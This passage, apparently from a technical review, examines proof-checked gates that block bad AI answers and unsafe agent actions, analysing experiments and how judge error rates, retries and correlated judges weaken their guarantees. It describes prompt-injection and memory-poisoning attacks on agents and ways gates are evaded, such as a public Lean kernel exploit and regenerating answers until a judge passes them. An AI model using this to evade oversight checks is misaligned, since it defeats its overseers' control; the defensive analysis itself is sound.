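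Pinning means fixing the exact versions of Lean, its libraries and any second checker until the operator decides to change them. An auditor can then reproduce an old decision, and an upgrade cannot change the gate unnoticed. But a pinned kernel keeps its known faults. Lean 4.30, the version for which Mian and Siddique wrote their axiom audit, has the fault behind the Collatz disproof, so a gate that still checks new proofs with that version has it too. Instructions for exploiting the fault are public.

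For a gate with a single proof, the operator can leave the running program unchanged and recheck the proof on each new kernel. This may take some work because, according to the notes for version 4.33.0, a changed default can stop tactics from applying lemmas they used to apply. For a gate that accepts a new proof with every answer, the operator should install repairs to both checkers immediately. The operator can then replay stored certificates through the repaired kernel to find any that relied on the fault, though people may already have acted on the corresponding answers.

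Such a gate can also filter submissions before the kernel checks them. Several of the 2026 faults required unusual definitions of inductive types, or programs that run inside Lean and send definitions directly to the kernel. A certificate needs neither, because the operator has already defined its record types, so the gate could reject any submission that contains either. The filter would then be another program that has to be correct.

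### The assumption that Lean's rules are consistent

Even a kernel without bugs can be trusted only if the rules it applies are consistent, meaning that they allow no proof of `False`. If the rules of Lean's type theory were inconsistent, every statement would have a proof that the kernel would accept.

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory that includes enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A proof in Lean that Lean's rules are consistent, without further assumptions, would therefore show that they are inconsistent. The same limit applies to Lean4Lean. Carneiro may eventually prove that the checker follows Lean's rules, but any proof in Lean that those rules are consistent would need a further assumption.

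Logicians instead prove that one theory is consistent if another is. In earlier work, Carneiro showed that Lean is consistent if ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent with the assumption that there are n inaccessible cardinals for each whole number n. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size so large that the usual operations on smaller sets never reach it. Lean arranges its types in a hierarchy of universes, and each of these cardinals provides a set large enough to stand for one universe. Set theorists have worked with such assumptions for decades without finding a contradiction, which is good evidence that they are consistent but not a proof.

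That result concerns the theory before Lean 4. Carneiro says nested inductive types and a new rule about records change the theory enough that the old proof no longer applies directly, although work by Sebastian Ullrich covers some of the changes.

Even if Lean's own theory is consistent, adding axioms to it, such as Koomullil's false one about subtracting lists, can make it inconsistent. Kang and Kim also require the formal system to be fixed before the statement to prove is chosen. A gate that let the model choose axioms along with its answer would fail that condition.

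For most gates, an inconsistency in Lean's theory is a much smaller worry than a bug in its implementation. The Lean developers' postmortem describes the Collatz fault as a mistake in the implementation, not in the theory. A theorem about adding weights and comparing them with a limit needs only elementary arithmetic, so its truth doesn't depend on inaccessible cardinals. If somebody found a contradiction involving Lean's higher universes, developers who had proved their gate once could redo the proof in a weaker theory. A gate that accepts new proofs from a model would be at greater risk, because the model could use the contradiction to get any answer released until the operator shut the gate down.

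## Experiments on gates and what they measured

A gate can follow its rule on every input and still let through bad outputs or block good ones. Experiments measure how often each happens. The catch rate is the share of bad outputs that the gate blocks, and the miss rate is the share that it lets through. The false-block rate is the share of acceptable outputs that it blocks. These rates depend on the oracle, the choice of rule, and whether the program follows the rule. Most published tests compare a gate with no gate, or with a quite different check, so a good score doesn't show what the proof contributed.

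### Altered answers to HotpotQA questions

Koomullil's Pilot A tests the answer gate on HotpotQA, a public set of questions that mostly need facts from more than one Wikipedia passage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote answers of one to three sentences from the paragraphs known to contain the facts, so the pilot doesn't test mistakes in retrieval. For 300 questions, GPT-5 then altered one claim in the answer, for example by negating it. Three models judged whether the sources contradicted each altered answer, and Koomullil kept the 264 on which a majority agreed. Another 225 answers stayed as Claude wrote them. Koomullil excluded the 22 in which Claude had replied that it lacked information, because blocking a refusal does no harm, which left 203 unaltered answers.

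Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite split the answers into atomic claims, and GPT-5 scored each claim for support and contradiction. The thresholds for both scores were 0.5, and the limit on contradicted and contested weight was 0.05. Koomullil varied θ_e, the minimum share of weight that supported claims must hold, from 0.50 to 1.00.

At θ_e = 0.50 the gate blocked all 264 altered answers and 13 of the 203 unaltered ones, a false-block rate of 6.4 percent. Koomullil compared it with three other checks. The first blocks an answer if any claim's contradiction score, multiplied by the claim's weight, reaches 0.5. The second compares the embedding of the answer with those of the passages. The third generates several answers to the same question and blocks if their claims disagree.

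| Check | Altered answers blocked | Unaltered answers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Gate, θ_e = 0.50 | 100% | 6.4% |
| Gate, θ_e = 0.90 | 100% | 22.7% |
| Contradiction score alone | 97.7% | 4.4% |
| Embedding similarity, threshold 0.85 | 99.2% | 23.2% |
| Embedding similarity, threshold 0.90 | 100% | 26.6% |
| Agreement among five answers | 29.2% | 26.1% |

### How much of this is due to the gate

The contradiction score alone, using the same GPT-5 scores but without the support threshold, four statuses or certificate, did nearly as well as the full gate. It caught 258 altered answers and blocked 9 good ones, while the full gate caught six more altered answers and blocked four more good ones. If the two checks were equally good at catching alterations, a split of six to none would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time. The simple check flagged the altered claim itself in all 264 cases,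 but six answers still got through, probably because multiplying by the weight pushed a low-weight claim below 0.5. If so, the gate's small lead comes from how its rule treats weights, and both checks catch most alterations because of GPT-5's scores.

The figure of 6.4 percent also depends on picking the most favorable threshold, which was the lowest value of θ_e that Koomullil tried. At θ_e = 0.90, which the main results label as the registered setting, the gate blocked 22.7 percent of the good answers. The hypothesis required only that some value of θ_e perform well, and Koomullil found that value on the same answers used to report the result.

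The choice to join the passages mattered even more. In the reported run, GPT-5 read them all as one text, whereas the certificate in the paper takes each claim's highest score over separate passages. When Koomullil scored the passages separately, the gate still caught every altered answer, but at θ_e = 0.50 it blocked 35.0 percent of the good ones. Many HotpotQA answers combine facts from different passages, so no single passage supports the combined claim. The gate then counts the claim as unknown, and the support test can fail.

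The certificate can handle the joined text if someone enters it as a single passage. The lemma about released answers then holds as it does for separate passages, whether the gate blocks 6 percent of good answers or 35 percent.

But joining the passages into one text makes it almost impossible for a claim to be marked contested, the status meant for sources that disagree with each other. A text's three scores add up to 1 and both thresholds were 0.5, so a claim can be contested only if its support and contradiction scores are both exactly 0.5. The reported run therefore hardly tested this status.

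In its comparison with embedding similarity, the paper also probably states the blocking rule backwards. Under the stated rule, the check blocks an answer when its similarity to a passage is at or above the threshold, so a higher threshold should block fewer answers. In the results, a higher threshold blocks more answers, and a threshold of 1.00 blocks all of them. The program presumably blocked answers below the threshold.

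At a threshold of 0.50, embedding similarity caught 43.2 percent of the altered answers and blocked only 1.0 percent of the others. This would be surprising if the altered answers differed from the rest in just one detail, because adding "not" or changing a name leaves most of an answer's wording in place. They may also have differed in length or style, which could have made them easier for other checks to catch as well.

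### GPT-5 as author, judge and scorer

GPT-5 wrote the alterations, helped select them as one of three judges, and then served as the gate's scoring oracle. Contradictions that GPT-5 tends to overlook were therefore less likely to enter the test. The other two judges, neither of them human, could outvote it, but all three agreed in 93.6 percent of cases. The judges rejected 36 of the 300 candidates. If all 36 had been real contradictions that the gate would have missed, the catch rate would fall from 100 to 88 percent. That is an extreme assumption, but the test still contains only contradictions that most of the judges recognized.

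The paper is inconsistent about which models were the judges. The method description lists Claude Opus 4.5, but the software settings list Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that wrote the answers.

Koomullil reports that all six pre-registered hypotheses passed. But the pilot ran three times, and Koomullil rewrote three of the hypotheses after seeing earlier results:

- One had required the gate to beat embedding similarity by 60 percentage points at every setting, which is impossible once both catch everything.
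- One had predicted that embedding similarity would never catch more than 30 percent, but it reached 100 percent.
- One had set a minimum for the judges' agreement after correcting for chance. The lowest value for any pair was −0.014, and Koomullil dropped the requirement because the statistic breaks down when judges nearly always agree.

These reasons are sensible, and the paper documents the changes. But Koomullil wrote the final hypotheses to fit data already seen and then tested them on the same benchmark, so passing them is weak confirmation. The paper reports that the first version failed most of its hypotheses. Two later changes, joining the passages and excluding refusals, also lowered the false-block rate.

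The early runs also revealed a fault in the oracles that no proof about the gate would detect. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 use part of their output limit for hidden reasoning. When Koomullil set the limit too low, some calls returned empty text, and the ordinary logs did not show this. The fault affected scoring, splitting, alterations and judging.

### A proved bound on similarity

Pilots B and B′ concern the retrieval step. Let E(x) be the embedding of a query x, and let R² be the largest squared distance between E(x) and the embedding e′ of any paraphrase on a declared list. Koomullil's similarity theorem states that for every document embedding d of length 1,

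|⟨E(x), d⟩ − ⟨e′, d⟩|² ≤ R²

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is the similarity score. Since d has length 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the left side is at most the squared distance between E(x) and e′. A paraphrase on the list therefore can't change any document's score by more than R. The theorem doesn't cover unlisted paraphrases. The mathematics is standard, but the Lean version relies on the faulty axiom about subtracting lists.

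The bound would also hold for an embedding model that mapped every text to the same point, which would be useless for retrieval. Koomullil therefore measured whether edits that change a query's meaning move the embedding farther than paraphrases do. GPT-5 wrote 25 paraphrases and 15 meaning-changing edits for each text. A text passed if its closest meaning-changing edit was farther away than its most distant paraphrase. Of 209 short questions, 29.7 percent passed with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and 19.6 percent with an open model. For 64 longer passages of about 110 tokens each, the rates were 100 and 98.4 percent. Negating a short question changes one or two words, while paraphrasing it may change most of them.

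These rates measure the embedding models, since the bound holds whether or not a text passes. The bound was also a poor predictor of when a paraphrase would change the search results. Paraphrases changed the top ten documents in 81 to 85 percent of trials with short questions and in 63 to 73 percent with long passages. The certificate predicted these changes with an F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false predictions, of 0.13 to 0.15 out of a maximum of 1.

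### Answers taken from tables

Ren tested EG-VAR on 120 numerical questions from TableBench, a public set of questions about tables. EG-VAR answered all 120 correctly. The same model with the same tools but without the gate answered 114 correctly, and a model that simply read the table and answered once got 107 right.

In this test EG-VAR worked from formal statements prepared in advance. When language models wrote the statements instead, Claude Sonnet misstated 3.3 percent of 120 questions and Claude Opus misstated 1.7 percent. Ren attributes another 4.2 percent of disagreements with the reference answers to ambiguous questions and 1.7 percent to faults in the benchmark. The misstatements come from the translating model, not the kernel. They are about as common as the six errors that the ungated model made in the first test, although the two tests aren't directly comparable.

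In another test, Ren changed figures in the tables to conflict with what models learned in training. EG-VAR followed the altered table every time, in five subject areas and with two models. Without the gate, Sonnet followed the table 80 to 90 percent of the time with tools and 50 to 80 percent without them. Each group had only 20 claims.

EG-VAR's result follows from its rule that a published answer must come from a proof based on logged tool readings. The experiment confirms that the software applied this rule and that the problem it addresses is real. Requiring answers to follow the table helps only when the table is right. A simpler program that copied the tool's result might have done as well on single-lookup questions. For longer calculations, the kernel also rules out faulty steps between the readings and the answer.

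### Unsafe actions in a sandbox

In Pilot C, a GPT-5 agent worked on files in a temporary folder with nine tools, including ones that delete and move files. Koomullil had planned to plant malicious instructions in the text the agent read, but in a preliminary check GPT-5 refused more than 95 percent of them. Koomullil therefore inserted 18 handwritten unsafe actions directly into the runs. This tests the gate separately from the agent, but does not measure how often an agent would propose such actions.

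| Check | Unsafe actions blocked | Harmless deletions and similar actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 18 | 0 of 6 |
| Deny-list of forbidden patterns | 5 of 18 | 0 of 6 |
| Gate with preconditions | 12 of 18 | 0 of 6 |

The gate blocked 12 of the 18 actions (67 percent), short of the registered target of 95 percent. All 12 broke a declared condition. The six that passed broke none. They were the five deletions within the budget and the move that no age condition covered.

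Koomullil also reports that the gate caught 12 of 13 attacks aimed at a declared condition. The figure counts the move as a miss, even though it broke no condition.

The 67 percent rate therefore reflects how well the list of attacks matched the list of rules. If the harmful series had contained twenty deletions instead of six, the same gate would have blocked 26 of 32 unsafe actions, or 81 percent.

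The absence of false blocks is weak evidence too, because the deny-list and the run without a gate also had none. With only six cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for the false-block rate extends to 45.9 percent. Koomullil also excluded one block in a harmless run, where the agent tried to inspect a path outside the sandbox, because the action would only have read information.

### Attacks that a gate can recognize

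Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena, that pair ordinary software tasks with harmful side tasks. MonitoringBenchHonest supplied 199 harmful and 218 harmless runs, and LinuxArena supplied 145 harmful and 1,372 harmless runs. On the runs in scope, Tether blocked every attack. It wrongly blocked 2.3 percent of harmless runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 5.0 percent on LinuxArena.

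The 100 percent covers only runs in scope, so it isn't the share of all attacks that Tether would stop. An attack is out of scope if it works through something Tether doesn't trace, such as a database or a background program. It is also out of scope if it breaks no rule about data or privileges, as when it inserts malicious code into a file the agent may edit. Tether can block all contact with untraced programs, but that would also stop harmless tasks that need a database, and the false-block rates for runs in scope wouldn't count those blocks.

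The test is still valuable because it covers the unproved step from commands to abstract actions. If Tether had often missed data flows in that step, attacks would have got through. Every task used the same policy, but the starting labels differed, so somebody had to tell Tether which files were sensitive in each task.

In *PerMIT*, Jiang and colleagues tested the gate against Trojan Hippo, a set of attacks that plant an instruction in the agent's memory for a later session. They observed no successful attack, whether the agent or a small verifying model checked the displayed values. Their theorems already rule out routes that bypass the confirmation gate, as long as the software enforces the interface. The test adds evidence about the verifiers, which rejected the values that would have completed an attack. An attacker who studied a particular verifier might still find wording it accepts.

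For shared memory, the researchers let communities of up to 90 agents build a common store of knowledge on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The communities approved none of the malicious entries that the researchers injected directly. New agents with access to the store did significantly better on unseen telecom tasks than agents without it. A simulation of five billion attempts to promote an entry agreed with the mathematical bounds on poisoning. The simulation used assumed error rates for the verifiers, so it supports the calculation but doesn't show how accurate real verifiers are.

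### Similar results without a prover

NOMOS has no theorem about its gate, so it helps show how much a benchmark result depends on having such a theorem. Yu and colleagues ran Gemma 4, an open 26-billion-parameter model, on τ²-bench and counted how many of its state-changing calls broke the written policy.

| Domain | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 calls (66.3%) | 3 of 116 calls (2.6%) |
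| Retail | 188 of 611 calls (30.8%) | 40 of 582 calls (6.9%) |

The airline agent made far fewer state-changing calls with the gate, but the number that complied with the policy fell only from 119 to 113, which suggests that the gate stopped little useful work. In retail, the number of compliant calls rose from 423 to 542. Success on airline tasks also became more consistent. The chance of succeeding in all five of five attempts, divided by the chance of succeeding in a single attempt, rose from 0.51 to 0.67.

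Yu and colleagues counted violations with a separate set of reference rules written by hand. The results therefore measure how well the compiled rules agree with the reference rules, which could themselves misstate the policy.

Another experiment compared NOMOS with Progent on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which malicious text in tool results is meant to divert an agent from its task. In Progent, a model writes the permissions for each request, and an ordinary program then checks every tool call against them.

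| Banking tasks | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

Most of Progent's failures came from two requests to pay a bill. Neither request named the recipient's account, so permissions based on the request couldn't restrict who got paid, and Progent let the attacker's account number through. NOMOS takes its rule about known recipients from the bank's policy, so the rule applies however the user words the request. Both systems enforce their rules mechanically, so the difference in results comes from the choice of rule.

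In 8 of 288 attack runs, the agent redirected the malicious payment to someone already in the account's history. The policy allows such payments, so the zero doesn't include them. The agent's completion rate on harmless tasks was 8.3 percentage points lower with NOMOS than without a gate. With only 16 tasks, the 95 percent interval for this difference runs from a loss of 20.8 points to a gain of 2.1.

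An ordinary check that rules can obtain the facts they need reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo's three other groups of tasks. With a version of the compiler that omitted the check, attacks succeeded through an executed call in 14.3, 2.1 and 7.3 percent of runs. With the check, the rates were 0, 0.7 and 0 percent. On two of the three groups, the two versions also extracted their rules separately, so the check may not account for the whole difference.

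Before using a set of rules, Yu and colleagues also tested it on old transcripts of the agent running without a gate. In a domain used for development, they found a rule that would have refused 95.9 percent of one tool's calls in successful runs. This kind of test can reveal harmful false blocks without a theorem or another model call.

NOMOS shows that a gate can get good benchmark results without a prover. A proof can cover inputs that the benchmark doesn't contain, but the benchmark score doesn't measure that coverage.

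### Whether Lean took part in the decisions

Some of these experiments may not run Lean when the gate allows or blocks something. Koomullil published each pilot as a self-contained Python project, separate from the Lean files. He calls the Pilot C gate "Lean-checked" in the results, but his description of the test doesn't mention a call to Lean before each action. The compiled Lean example for actions also uses a counter instead of a file system. The block rates in Pilot C therefore probably come from Python versions of the conditions.

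| Experiment | What decided during the test | Lean's role |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | Apparently a Python program | Proofs about the certificate, in separate files |
| Pilot C | Probably Python versions of the conditions | Proofs about action certificates, in separate files |
| EG-VAR | Lean's kernel, for each proposed proof | Checks the proof behind every answer |
| Tether | Lean's evaluator, which runs the policy | Also checks proofs about the policy in advance |
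| PerMIT | Software around the two models, with a verifier at the gate | Proofs about the single-user core |
| NOMOS | An ordinary program | None |

Ren's results are the only ones in which the kernel accepts or rejects a new proof while the system is answering.

### Time and cost

The cost of a gate comes mainly from gathering its inputs. In Koomullil's answer gate, the kernel's check is quick, but a model first has to split the answer into claims and score them. With five claims and ten passages, scoring every pair takes 50 comparisons. Joining the passages reduces this to five, but each comparison involves a longer text. Koomullil estimates that the most thorough combination of certificates could cost 5 to 20 times as much as generating the answer alone, but hasn't measured it. Based on this estimate, Koomullil recommends the approach only where an error costs roughly ten times as much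 as the checking.

A gate that looks up facts takes much less time and computation than one that calls a language model. According to Yu and colleagues, NOMOS decides in microseconds and makes no model calls. For comparison, they rebuilt PolicyGuard, which has a language model read the whole conversation before each state-changing call. Their version made 347 such checks in 250 airline simulations and increased the average running time by 74 percent.

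EG-VAR and Tether do more work for each decision. EG-VAR runs Lean again after every failed proof, and Tether first tries each command on a disposable copy of the file system. PerMIT needs a verdict from a person or a model the first time a user's agent passes a new value to a sensitive tool.

### Who has repeated the results

The figures for all five gates come from the people who built them, and none of the papers reports a replication by an outside group. Koomullil has made the code and data public, which makes checking easier, but the scripts reuse stored model replies by default. Rerunning them with those replies can confirm the tables and the arithmetic, but not whether GPT-5 would give the same claims the same scores again.

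Yu and colleagues repeated their tests with a second agent model, Llama-3.3-70B. On the airline tasks, the gate reduced the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy from 86.9 to 7.1 percent. Only 28 state-changing calls remained with the gate, compared with 413 without it. On the banking tasks, no attack reached its goal, although the agent sent a diverted payment to a known recipient in 11 of 140 runs. This is evidence that the rules work with more than one agent, but the same team ran the test with the same rules.

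Their test of Progent comes closer to an independent repetition, although they ran it to compare a rival system with their own. Progent's developers had reported an attack success rate of 1.0 percent with permissions written by a model, and a drop of about 3 percentage points in the share of tasks completed. Yu and colleagues used a different model and only the banking tasks, and measured an attack success rate of 5.6 percent and a drop of 16.7 points. Successful attacks fell sharply in both tests, but the remaining attack success rate and the drop in completed tasks were several times larger in the second.

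## What an oracle's error rate does to the guarantee

Pilot A measured a miss rate and a false-block rate on one sample of answers, but a user needs to know what share of released answers are bad. That share depends on the theorem about the gate, the oracle's error rate and the quality of the generator.

### Adding an error rate to a theorem

Call an answer bad if the retrieved documents really contradict more of it than the operator's limit allows. Suppose somebody has proved that the gate never releases a bad answer when its oracle judges that answer correctly. If the gate does release a bad answer, the oracle must have been wrong about it. Every release of a bad answer therefore involves an oracle error, so

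P(gate releases the answer | answer is bad) ≤ P(oracle errs on the answer | answer is bad)

The left side, the miss rate m, can be lower than the right side because some errors don't cause a miss. For example, a scoring model may overlook one contradiction in an answer but still block the answer because it catches another. The inequality holds even if the errors are not independent.

Without a proof, the right side would need a second term for the chance that the program misapplies its own rule. If tests had already bounded the program's error rate at 0.01 percent and the oracle errs on 1 percent of bad answers, the proof lowers the bound only from 1.01 to 1 percent. The proof helps more against an attacker who searches for an input that the program mishandles, because a low average error rate doesn't prevent the attacker from finding one.

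### The bad share of released answers

Let π be the share of the generator's answers that are bad, and f the false-block rate. Of all answers, a share πm are bad and get released, and a share (1 − π)(1 − f) are good and get released. The bad share of released answers is therefore

πm / (πm + (1 − π)(1 − f))

In Pilot A the gate missed none of 264 altered answers, but its true miss rate, m, may still be above zero. If the cases are independent, the chance of no misses is (1 − m)²⁶⁴, which falls to 5 percent when m is about 1.1 percent. That value is the 95 percent upper bound on m. The rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of cases, gives almost the same bound.

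Here is what this bound and Pilot A's false-block rate of 6.4 percent imply for 10,000 answers:

| | π = 10% | π = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers from the generator | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Bad answers released | 11 | 102 |
| Good answers released | 8,424 | 936 |
| Bad share of released answers | 0.13% | 9.8% |

The same gate, with the same proof, gives very different results depending on the generator. The gate divides the odds that an answer is bad by (1 − f)/m, which is about 83 here. Those odds start low for questions within the generator's competence, but may start at 9 to 1 for questions outside it.

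The 1.1 percent bound also assumes that the 264 cases resemble the bad answers the gate will receive. In the extreme case where the gate would have missed all 36 altered answers that Pilot A's judges rejected, m would be 12 percent. The bad share would then be 1.4 percent at π = 10 percent and 54 percent at π = 90 percent.

### Trying until an answer passes

Many systems let the generator try again after the gate blocks an answer. Suppose the generator can only produce bad answers to a question, and the gate passes each one independently with probability m. The chance that at least one of N attempts passes is 1 − (1 − m)ᴺ. With m at 1.1 percent, it is about 43 percent for 50 attempts and 90 percent for 200.

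Most generators sometimes get the answer right. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for this case. Let s be the chance that the gate releases a single attempt, and a the chance that an attempt is both good and released. If the attempts at a question are independent and the system picks at random among those that pass, it delivers a good answer with probability

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

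The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, but a/s doesn't change. Iyengar calls a/s the precision ceiling, and it equals 1 minus the bad share in the formula above. More attempts raise the chance that the user gets an answer, but not the chance that a returned answer is good.

When questions vary in difficulty, retrying raises the share of released answers that are bad. Suppose half the questions are easy (π = 10 percent) and half are hard (π = 90 percent). With one attempt each, the gate releases mostly answers to easy questions, and about 1.2 percent of all released answers are bad. With unlimited attempts, every question eventually gets an answer, and the bad share rises to about 5 percent. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports this pattern for programs that had to pass unit tests. The generators solved easy tasks within a few attempts, and false passes were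 more common among the hard tasks that remained.

Real judges' errors are correlated across attempts. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged each of 774 agent runs eight times and gave the same verdict all eight times in 91.1 percent of them, so resubmitting the same text adds little. If a judge missed every bad answer on 1.1 percent of questions and none on the rest, 50 attempts would get a bad answer accepted on only 1.1 percent of questions, compared with 43 percent if errors were independent. But a generator that learns from each rejection could do better than 43 percent, because it can keep changing the part the judge objected to.

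### How accurate model judges are

Miss rates are much higher in tests larger than Pilot A. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) used the LLM-AggreFact benchmark to test a checker built by their company, Genstrata. The benchmark has 29,320 claims that people labeled as supported or unsupported by a source document. The checker, which combines three models, scored 79.5 percent in balanced accuracy, level with the best published single model. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims rejected, so guessing scores 50 percent.

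Two of the three models, used alone, each accepted about 89 percent of supported claims and rejected about 67 percent of unsupported ones. A gate that relied on either would have m = 33 percent and f = 11 percent, and would divide the odds that a claim is bad by only 2.7. The share of bad claims would fall from 10 percent before the gate to 4 percent among released claims, or from 90 percent to 77 percent.

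A stricter gate would release only the claims for which both models confidently found support. The models were right about 98.7 percent of these 5,911 claims, so the gate would have a lower bad share on this benchmark, 1.3 percent, but it would release only a fifth of the claims.

Scores on this benchmark have risen slowly. *HalluGuard* (2025) lists 77.2 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 75.9 percent for GPT-4o, both models from 2024. Mistakes in the human labels may be partly responsible. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), people reviewed cases where models disagreed with the labels in two other datasets. Correcting the labels raised the models' measured accuracy by 2.3 to 8.5 percentage points. Such a review can't find mistakes that a model and a label share, so the corrected figures may be too high. A smaller human review in *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) covered 25 apparent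 false alarms and confirmed none of them. In 22 cases, the judge had found a real error that the label didn't cover.

Average accuracy also hides differences between kinds of error. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, had seven models check 3,396 mostly synthetic claims against decisions of New York's highest court. The best models reached 97 percent accuracy. But across the models, claims that a decision did not address were harder to detect than claims it contradicted, and invented but plausible citations caused the largest drop in performance.

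*JuryProbe* (2026) found a similar weakness. Judges given the correct reference text still accepted 42 of 300 corrupted claims, in which the added text was absent from the reference but did not contradict it. An earlier version of the paper reported an error rate of zero because a simulation had used the correct labels in place of the judges' verdicts, which is the same mistake as assuming that an oracle is right and reporting the assumption as a result.

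Pilot A planted only contradictions, so we can infer little from its miss rate about unsupported additions. The gate counts these as unknown, and with θ_e at 0.50 it allows them to make up as much as half of an answer's weight. If the scoring model wrongly marks a false addition as supported, that addition helps the answer pass.

An oracle may also make more errors on the claims that matter most. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 1,913 claims from answers to questions in Japanese. All six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones.

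Operators can lower the miss rate by making the judge stricter, but they then block more good answers. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), GPT-5 found 84.4 percent of the legal hallucinations, but 40.8 percent of its alarms were correct. The Claude Code agent with Opus 4.8 found 62.8 percent, and 76.1 percent of its alarms were correct. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a prompt that told models to check the cited page raised the false alarm rate by 1.0 to 24.7 percentage points. The prompt made the models more skeptical in general without making them better at telling good citations from bad ones.

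### Several oracles, and errors they share

An error by either the splitting model or the scoring model can let a bad answer through Koomullil's answer gate. The chance that at least one of them errs is at most the sum of their error rates. If the splitting model drops the contradicted claim from 2 percent of bad answers and the scoring model misses it in 1.1 percent, the gate's miss rate is at most 3.1 percent. This bound holds whether or not the errors are independent, but it grows with every oracle in the chain.

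A second judge of the same claim makes a bad answer less likely to pass, because both judges would have to err. If each errs in 8 percent of cases and their errors are independent, both err in 0.64 percent. In practice their errors overlap heavily, so both err more often than that.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. The models were 91 to 93 percent accurate, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. With that correlation, two judges that each err 8 percent of the time would both err in about 4.8 percent of cases. The second judge would catch only about 40 percent of the first one's errors, although it is right in 92 percent of cases overall.

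For a larger panel, Hossain and colleagues calculate an effective number of judges, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation. Their main panel of ten open-weight judges had a correlation of 0.21, so it was worth about 3.5 independent judges. These figures come from judging preferences, and the correlations for judging contradictions may differ. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found shared errors on multiple-choice questions, especially between accurate models and between models from the same developer.

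A majority vote among such judges can therefore fail to help. Iyengar analyzed the verdicts of eight model judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Replacing one randomly chosen verdict with a majority of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 percent, and of right ones from 93.1 to 95.5 percent. The precision ceiling on an average problem hardly moved. Voting was worthwhile on GPQA, a set of science questions, where the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised that of right ones by 7 percent. Because voting amplifies the majority verdict, an operator has to measure whether most judges reject the wrong answers.

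The generator and the oracle can also share errors. Pilot A tested only deliberate alterations. A false statement that a generator writes because it learned something wrong may be harder to catch, since a judge trained on similar text may have learned the same error. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) gives some evidence that what a judge has already learned can override a document it is given. Two small judges rejected most legitimate updates to known facts, even when given the trusted source, because the source contradicted what they had learned. The system's second check held back 77 percent of all falsehoods about known facts but only 26 of the 42 (62 percent) that the judges had accepted. With so few cases the gap is uncertain, but multiplying the two checks' error rates would probably have understated how often a falsehood passes both.

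### When a measured rate stops applying

An operator may test an oracle on one kind of text and use it on another. On LLM-AggreFact, the balanced accuracy of Hobbs and Hinson's checker ranged from 60 to 91 percent across the eleven datasets. An operator who tested it only on the easiest dataset would have overestimated its balanced accuracy on the hardest by 31 percentage points.

Upgrading the generator can also change the miss rate, even if the oracle stays the same. Iyengar compared 17 models on programming tasks, with a fixed set of unit tests as the verifier. The tests passed 1.5 percent of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B and 31 percent of those from GPT-4o, a much stronger model. A larger share of a better generator's mistakes may therefore get through, even though it makes fewer of them.

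The remedy is to adjust the threshold, which is possible only for verifiers that give scores, since pass-or-fail tests have no threshold. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 scoring verifiers let through more wrong answers from the larger of two Llama models than from the smaller. After Iyengar set the threshold separately for each generator, so that 90 percent of its correct answers passed, only 9 did.

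Another problem is that when a system generates many candidates and submits the one with the highest score, errors in the scores help determine which one it submits. Choosing by one combined score gave correct answers to 86 to 93 percent of MATH-500 problems but only about 43 percent of GPQA questions. On GPQA, choosing at random among candidates that a single judge had accepted did better. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes a related effect in training, where heavy sampling gives rare wrong solutions more chances to enter the training data. *NOVA* (2026) models how keeping such errors leads a system to generate more of them.

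People can also deliberately word a text so that a model judge accepts it, and a miss rate measured on ordinary mistakes doesn't cover such texts.

### What statistics can guarantee

Conformal prediction uses labeled cases to give a guarantee about the next case, whatever model produced the scores. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual form, in which a user chooses an error level α and the method builds a set of possible answers that contains the right one with probability at least 1 − α.

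The same reasoning can set a gate's threshold. Suppose experts have identified n bad answers, and the scoring model has given each a contradiction score. Let k be the largest whole number that doesn't exceed α(n + 1), and suppose the threshold is the kth lowest of these scores. The gate misses a new bad answer only if the answer scores below the threshold, which puts its score among the k lowest of all n + 1. If the new answer is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, the chance of a miss is at most k/(n + 1), which is no more than α. With 264 bad answers and α at 5 percent, k is 13, and the chance of a miss is at most 13/265, or 4.9 percent.

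The assumption about the ranking follows from exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases would not change their joint probability. The guarantee covers only the average miss rate, so the gate could miss 10 percent of errors about allergies and none about doses if the two are equally common. The method also doesn't improve the scores. If they barely separate good answers from bad ones, the threshold that keeps misses below 5 percent will block most good answers.

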